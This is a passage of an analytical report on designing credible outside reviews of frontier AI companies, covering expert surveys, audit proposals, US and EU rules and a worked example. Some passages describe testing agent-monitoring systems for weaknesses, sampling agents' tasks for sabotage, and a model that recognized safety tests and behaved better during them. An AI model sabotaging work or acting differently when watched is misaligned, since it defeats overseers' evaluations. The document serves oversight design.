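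The job may have more influence than the survey suggests. Years of working in a regulatory agency may teach someone to prefer precaution, in which case statistically controlling for precaution hides part of the job's effect. Cautious people may also choose to become regulators, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference hardly matters to someone choosing a panel, because the members bring their attitudes with them either way.

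The "don't know" answers fit poorly with MacKenzie's certainty trough. He expected the people closest to a technology to be the most aware of its weaknesses, but developers were the most certain. He could reply that developers of nanomaterials belong in the trough because they use knowledge about toxicity that others produce, while the toxicologists who run the tests are less certain, as his theory predicts. But regulators also use the toxicologists' results, and they were the least certain of all.

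Confidence followed a similar pattern in energy research. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, combined 16 exercises in which 169 experts estimated what technologies such as solar power and carbon capture would cost in 2030. Experts from private companies were generally more confident than those from universities and government. Experts who answered in person were less confident, giving wider ranges than those who answered online or by mail. The study covered forecasts of cost rather than judgments of danger, but a panel's stated confidence may likewise depend partly on how its members were asked.

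### How much individual reviewers differ

Even reviewers with similar training can disagree widely. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), researchers asked 18 experienced reviewers, who knew the field's methods and risks, and 49 synthetic biology students, who were new to it, to assess the misuse potential of four real student projects. One involved insects that could carry biological material, and another involved making psilocybin, a hallucinogen.

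The reviewers rated the projects as less risky than the students did, at 2.3 on average against 2.9 on a five-point scale. But none of the reviewers thought synthetic biologists were generally too cautious, while 29% of the students did. The reviewers disagreed with one another as much as the students did. On two projects their ratings covered four of the five points, and their estimates of how much current synthetic biology could be misused ranged from 3% to 100%.

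Reviewers who found a project exciting or knew its topic well did not rate it as less risky, which counts against the simple idea that enthusiasm for one's own field leads people to underrate its risks. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and no reviewer was judging a project that their own career depended on. The reviewers also worked alone, and discussion might have brought their ratings closer together.

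Disagreement on this scale makes a single panel's verdict hard to interpret. Two of the eight reviewers who assessed the insect project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all qualified reviewers agreed with them, a randomly chosen panel of five would include no objectors 24% of the time (0.75⁵). For the psilocybin project, which one reviewer in eight wanted to stop, the same calculation gives 51%. Two panels with the same kind of members and the same remit could therefore reach different verdicts by chance, which may explain some of the differences between the historical panels. A panel of 12 would include no objectors to the insect project only about 3% of the time.

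### AI researchers and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a comparison of 1,013 American AI experts, whom it had found mainly through conference programs, and 5,410 US adults. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Forty-seven percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

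The gap may support the first expectation, since the experts' careers depend on AI, but it may also arise because experts know more about what AI can do for people and are unlikely to lose their jobs to it soon. The gap nearly vanished when Pew asked about regulation, with slightly more than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

Among the experts, about 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Both groups belonged to the field, so the difference fits the medical evidence that the employer matters. It could also arise because people who distrust AI companies prefer not to work for them.

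Researchers can be optimistic about AI overall and still worry seriously about the worst outcomes. In late 2023 Katja Grace, who had earlier written the case study of Asilomar, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

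The wording of the questions affected the answers in strange ways. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%, although an outcome can't be more likely when it must have one particular cause. They also asked when machines would outperform people at every task and when machines would be able to do every occupation. Although these questions sound almost alike, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for the first and by 2116 for the second.

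Members of the same profession gave answers that differed by 69 years because of how the question described the event. This is some of the best evidence for the third expectation because the questions were randomly assigned, which is impossible in a historical comparison of panels.

AI professionals also differ in how well they know the arguments about risk. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 of them and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. They may have been less worried because they didn't know the arguments, or they may never have looked into them because they saw no reason to worry.

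### Specialists and trained forecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists estimated higher risks than outsiders did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and published the results in 2023. It recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier contests at predicting world events. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, and could win money for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

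| Event by 2100 | Median specialist on that danger | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 1% | 0.01% |

This may only appear to contradict the expectation that insiders reassure, because many of the specialists studied the dangers of AI rather than building it for a living. Like METR, they could be biased toward alarm. Pew's conference authors and the tournament's specialists are both "AI experts", so a convener could assemble an optimistic or a pessimistic panel by choosing one kind over the other.

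Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two sides. The institute tried again in a smaller project, reported in 2024, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent about eight weeks reading, talking to experts and trying to identify why they disagreed. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. Both sides understood each other's arguments fairly well by then, but they still disagreed about how quickly the world usually changes and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs.

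Question wording also affected the public's answers. In the original study, the institute asked some members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. It gave others a list of rare events with their odds and asked for an answer in the same form, and their median was one in 15 million. With an effect this large, any single public estimate of extinction risk mostly reflects how the question was asked.

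By 2025 the institute could check some of the shorter-term forecasts. Specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than specialists. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by that year and specialists 8.6%. This is some evidence that closeness to the subject helps, and it is consistent with METR's surprise at how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. It does not show that the specialists were right about extinction, because people who forecast the near term well were no more or less worried about the long term than others.

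The institute has since begun surveying a standing panel of several hundred AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the first rounds, published in late 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts of AI's progress. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected slower progress, as did the public. The 2024 project had shown that people can agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

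### Do people trust diverse panels more?

A panel can be right and still fail to convince the public. *Beyond Neutrality*, by Zenklusen, Krishnan and Bertsou, tested whether the mix of members affects public trust. Two experiments in Britain, with 2,503 and 3,000 participants, described expert panels and randomly varied their range of academic disciplines and the members' social background, which was signaled by naming the cities and towns they came from.

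Both kinds of diversity increased trust significantly, though less among people on the political right. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the gains could be too small to matter much in practice. Participants also judged panels they had only read about, whereas a real panel would face hostile news coverage and arguments about its findings.

Focus groups in Britain and Switzerland suggest why people like diversity among experts. Zenklusen and colleagues report that participants thought of experts as a group with political leanings and wanted their recommendations to take account of ordinary people's lives. Participants took varied backgrounds as a sign that experts would do this. Some also valued diversity for its own sake.

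These experiments measured how people receive a verdict, so they cannot show which of the three expectations about the verdict itself is correct. They also tested diversity among experts without varying whether the experts worked in the field they were judging or took money from it. A panel of engineers, economists and lawyers from towns across Britain would count as diverse in both senses even if one AI company employed them all.

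## Designing credible AI risk assessments

Choosing a diverse panel is the easy part of setting up a review of an AI company's claims. The organizers must also decide who writes the question, who picks and pays the reviewers, what the reviewers may see, who can change their text, how they report disagreement, and who has to act on the findings. Three detailed proposals appeared in 2026, and several governments have written rules.

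### Three proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check AI companies' safety and security claims, much as accountants check financial statements. The auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage inside it even if the company never releases the model.

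The most useful part of the proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which readers could use to judge how far to trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and want it for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want the companies closest to the frontier to reach level 2 soon, at which auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. Auditors could rule out important deception by the company only at level 4, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

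*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., September 2026) describes how evaluators could work inside a company with the same access as employees who do similar work. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat processors. At a minimum, the evaluators would examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models deceive people or cheat. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months.

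Two short trials came first. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Reviewers working on site evidently also need the right permissions and more people.

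Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) made the third proposal in November, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An independent verification organization is a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Companies would have to pay for the checks through a common fund but could not choose who did them. An oversight body would license the evaluators, a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. Most of these bodies do not exist yet.

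Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to assess everyday uses, not just catastrophes. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check.

Some of the people who wrote these proposals would do the work they recommend. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that assess AI helped write the January paper, and two people who helped write the November paper run a testing initiative of the kind it favors. They know the practical problems well, but evaluators, like geoengineering researchers, have a professional interest in more of their own work.

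### Who sets the question

A company knows its own model best and can quickly frame the question a risk assessment should answer. But it may pick a question it can answer comfortably, as METR found when Anthropic asked its staff about full automation of research rather than partial speedup. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that planning includes deciding which harms to emphasize, whom to consult and how much risk to accept. A company that does its own planning therefore makes many of the important decisions before any reviewer is involved.

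Reviewers could set the question themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own criteria and investigate unexpected findings. But reviewers also have dangers they prefer to focus on. The agencies behind the American nanotechnology strategy could dismiss some criticism by saying the committee had answered a question nobody asked.

A regulator or legislature has the best claim to decide what level of risk the public should bear, but it is slow, and its definitions may soon be out of date. It still seems the best choice to set the main question, provided that reviewers can add their own. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their plan before testing begins, then report planned tests separately from anything they explored later. Readers could then see which questions the government asked and which the reviewers thought it had missed.

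### Who picks the reviewers

Companies have a decent argument for choosing their own reviewers, because they must trust these people with valuable secrets and they know which specialists can understand the system. But they can also bias a review, without corrupting anyone, by inviting experts who already agree with them.

Under the November proposal, evaluators would submit plans and an independent committee would choose among them. The company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or without the right qualifications, but could not seek out a lenient one.

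Expertise is still scarce, which is probably the developers' strongest objection. There are few qualified evaluators, and many of them know people at the companies. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and fear an ideological "monoculture". An independent committee choosing from that pool would still get people with social ties to the companies.

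Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could make assessments worse, since the FDA's committees seem to have lost expertise when Congress tightened their rules. As a compromise, these specialists could give evidence and answer questions but not vote. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organizations combine their expertise, and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. Statisticians and accident investigators from other industries could also join the panel, even if they don't know how to train a model.

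### Who pays

Having the AI company pay its assessors directly is simple, and it puts the cost on whoever creates the risk. This arrangement failed badly before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to judge their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another, and agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

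With a compulsory fund, companies would still pay for evaluations, but an evaluator's next contract would not depend on a favorable verdict. American drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators for finishing agreed stages of work. They would not pay more for finding more faults, because that would reward alarmism. Evaluators also could not sell advice to the companies they assess.

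The fund needs a law to make companies pay, and a handful of large companies would supply most of the money. These companies could not easily reward an individual evaluator, but they could lobby together for lower fees or a weaker overseer.

Donors can pay for outside reviews, as they do for METR's work. This avoids commercial pressure, but donors have opinions about AI and can lose interest. An endowment gives more security, though not complete independence. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta for further money. Governments could pay from taxes, but politicians might cut the budget of a reviewer they disliked.

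### What the reviewers may see

Reviewers who work only from published documents have no obligations to the AI company they assess, and anyone can repeat their work. But they can't check the facts from inside the company, as METR did at Anthropic, and that kind of access requires the company's permission.

Developers' fear of leaks has some basis, because evaluators working on site will come across secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take out. They argue that on-site work can be safer than sending sensitive material elsewhere. Companies may also worry that evaluators will find something that leads to a lawsuit. Clear publication rules can reduce the uncertainty, but a company should not be able to avoid liability by keeping investigators out.

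Delay is harder to deal with. Leading laboratories release a model about every two months on average, according to a figure Kalkar and colleagues cite, while METR's longest review of Anthropic took 11 weeks on site. A reviewer who starts over with each model may finish after the company has replaced it. Continuous access would help, and so would having findings expire automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

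Someone also has to settle disagreements about access. In the November proposal, evaluators list the evidence they need, the company can offer alternatives, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the company still does not provide the evidence, evaluators can report that they had too little to reach a conclusion. Without this rule, a company that withholds the worst evidence may get a better verdict than one that hands it over.

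### Who may edit or veto the text

A company with a veto over publication may show reviewers more, because it can correct a dangerous disclosure before anyone else sees it. But when a review is missing, the public cannot tell whether the company was hiding something.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would control everything else and say when a deletion matters to the conclusions. Developers would still decide which passages are sensitive, so an arbitrator with security clearance should probably make the final decision.

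Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluators examined, their overall result and its limits, along with anonymous findings pooled from many reviews. This protects secrets, but readers could learn less about an individual company than they already do from METR's published reviews.

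Companies should still be able to correct mistakes, provided that reviewers also publish their criticism of the original claim, as METR has done.

### How dissent is published

A single agreed text gives officials a clear message and makes it harder for a company to quote only the friendliest reviewer, but it may also hide the most useful information in the review. The public learned much more from the 12–6 vote on Fouchier's bird flu paper than it would have from a statement that the board favored publication.

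Votes do not show why people disagreed, so dissenters need space to write their own reasons. However, industry and campaigners will each quote whichever part suits them, and a named dissenter may not be invited back. Reviewers could sign their dissents by default but withhold their names if they have good reason to fear retaliation.

The proposals are weaker on disagreement than on money or access. Under the November plan, unresolved disputes between a company and its evaluators stay visible in the record, and reports explain conflicting results. But the plan does not say what an evaluator should do after losing an argument with colleagues. That gap matters because experienced reviewers differed widely over the same synthetic biology projects.

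### Who must act

The company can fix a problem fastest, so Charnock and colleagues want it to put a senior employee in charge of the response and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and then to the government if nobody else dealt with them. Directors can overrule managers, but they must also consider the company's survival and its investors.

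Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and customers, who then decide what to do. This keeps evaluators from making political decisions, but it could also leave everyone waiting for someone else to act, roughly as happened with the British advice on nanoparticles. A regulator with a deadline and the power to restrict a model would reduce that danger, though it might stop something useful because of a mistaken or politically motivated judgment.

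Critics also worry that a weak review is worse than none because it lends a company false credibility. Kalkar and colleagues quote other researchers who describe an evaluation limited to what a developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". In Connecticut's new pilot program, companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but a company could also use the result of a shallow review against someone its system harmed. The legal benefit should depend on how much the evaluators were able to see.

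### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duty of outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act | Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No audit; large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California; no audit |
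| Illinois's SB 315 | Became law in July 2026 | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary framework | Government can see some models up to 30 days before release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary, with six companies | Hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 |

The European Code covers general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. It excuses a company from using outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

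California and New York both considered requiring audits. A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. California's expert working group had also recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but neither state's final law includes them.

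New York enacted an audit duty, then removed it. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Large developers must instead publish their safety framework and summaries of their own risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. A new state office can write further reporting rules.

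Disclosure has some value because a company can get into trouble for breaking a published promise. But the advocacy group ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state would enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It also pointed out that a company could comply while saying it did essentially nothing about a risk it thought unimportant. Checking is harder still because companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the published framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

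Illinois has gone furthest toward independent audits. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, they will audit compliance with the law, which is a narrower job than deciding whether a company's estimate of catastrophic risk is right. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state recognize independent verification organizations but doesn't require companies to use them. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months.

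The executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities if the companies agree. It gives agencies no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet that same month the government forced Anthropic to disable two models, so companies offered a voluntary review could still face sudden compulsory orders.

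In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether their internal controls were working, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

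The six companies have since promised to hire their auditors by December 31 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. An auditor could also find that every control works as designed without checking whether the controls address the right dangers.

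### A worked example

Suppose a company claims that its new model poses a very low risk of catastrophe. No current law would require the company to complete the whole process below, and the figures are only illustrations.

**Framing the question.** A regulator asks how likely a company's AI model, with its current safeguards, is to contribute within six months to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. California and New York use those thresholds to define catastrophe. After consulting the public, and before seeing the company's evidence, the regulator defines "very low" as less than one in 10,000. It also lists what the question leaves out, such as job losses. The company therefore can't choose a convenient question or let readers decide for themselves what "very low" means, and nobody can honestly present the answer as proof that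 the model is safe in every respect.

The fund administrator appoints two AI evaluators, a cybersecurity specialist, a statistician and an aviation accident investigator. The company shows that one evaluator owns shares in a competitor, and the administrator replaces that person. Because the administrator makes the appointments, the company can't choose reviewers it expects to give approval. The mix of professions also makes the reviewers less likely to share a professional blind spot, as the physicists judging the particle collider seem to have done.

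Before gathering evidence, the reviewers record what they plan to test and what results would count against the claim. They work inside the company and draw their own random sample of 3,000 tasks from the 10 million its AI agents carry out in a year. They find no sabotage. At the 95% confidence level, this rules out a rate above about one in 1,000 tasks, but there could still be up to 10,000 acts of sabotage a year.

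The reviewers also plant some fake sabotage to test their own methods and catch only half, so the limit doubles to about one in 500, or 20,000 acts a year. Most sabotage would not cause a catastrophe, but the clean sample alone can't establish a risk below one in 10,000. The company must also show that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe or that its safeguards would stop it. Drawing the sample independently guards against selective evidence, and planting cases helps keep reviewers from assuming that there was no sabotage when they simply missed it.

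Each reviewer then writes down a private estimate before reading the company's conclusion. Otherwise the company's answer could pull theirs toward it.

**Searching for counterarguments.** The administrator hires a second team to make the strongest case that the company is wrong. The team sees the same evidence and earns the same fee whatever it finds. It discovers that the model often recognized safety tests and suggests that the model behaved better as a result. The two teams question each other in front of the reviewers, as opposing scientists did before the Cambridge board. This questioning makes it harder for a group that already expects a low risk to ignore evidence against that view.

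**Writing the dissent.** After the debate, four reviewers put the risk at one in 100,000. The fifth takes the test results more seriously and puts it at one in 100. The median estimate, one in 100,000, is well below the limit. But if each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the overall risk is the average of the five estimates, about one in 500, which is 20 times the limit.

The average of the five estimates depends almost entirely on one person, who may be wrong. Reporting only the median would hide that person's view. The review therefore includes all five estimates, and the dissenter writes a separate section explaining the disagreement and what evidence might settle it. The other four can reply to that section but cannot edit it.

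The company has two weeks before publication to correct errors and request deletions. An arbitrator lets it remove the details of a security weakness but not an embarrassing test result. The reviewers publish the company's original claim, its corrections, their own findings and a note on which deletions affect the conclusions. They also say how much they had to accept without checking. These steps prevent the company from hiding bad results and stop readers from mistaking a corrected argument for one that was sound from the start.

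The regulator has 30 days to publish a decision on the findings. In this case, it lets the company keep using the model under tighter limits while the reviewers run the experiment the dissenter asked for, though it could have accepted the majority's view instead. The company must say which recommendations it will follow and by when. If it substantially changes the model or has a serious incident, the verdict expires and the reviewers reassess the model.
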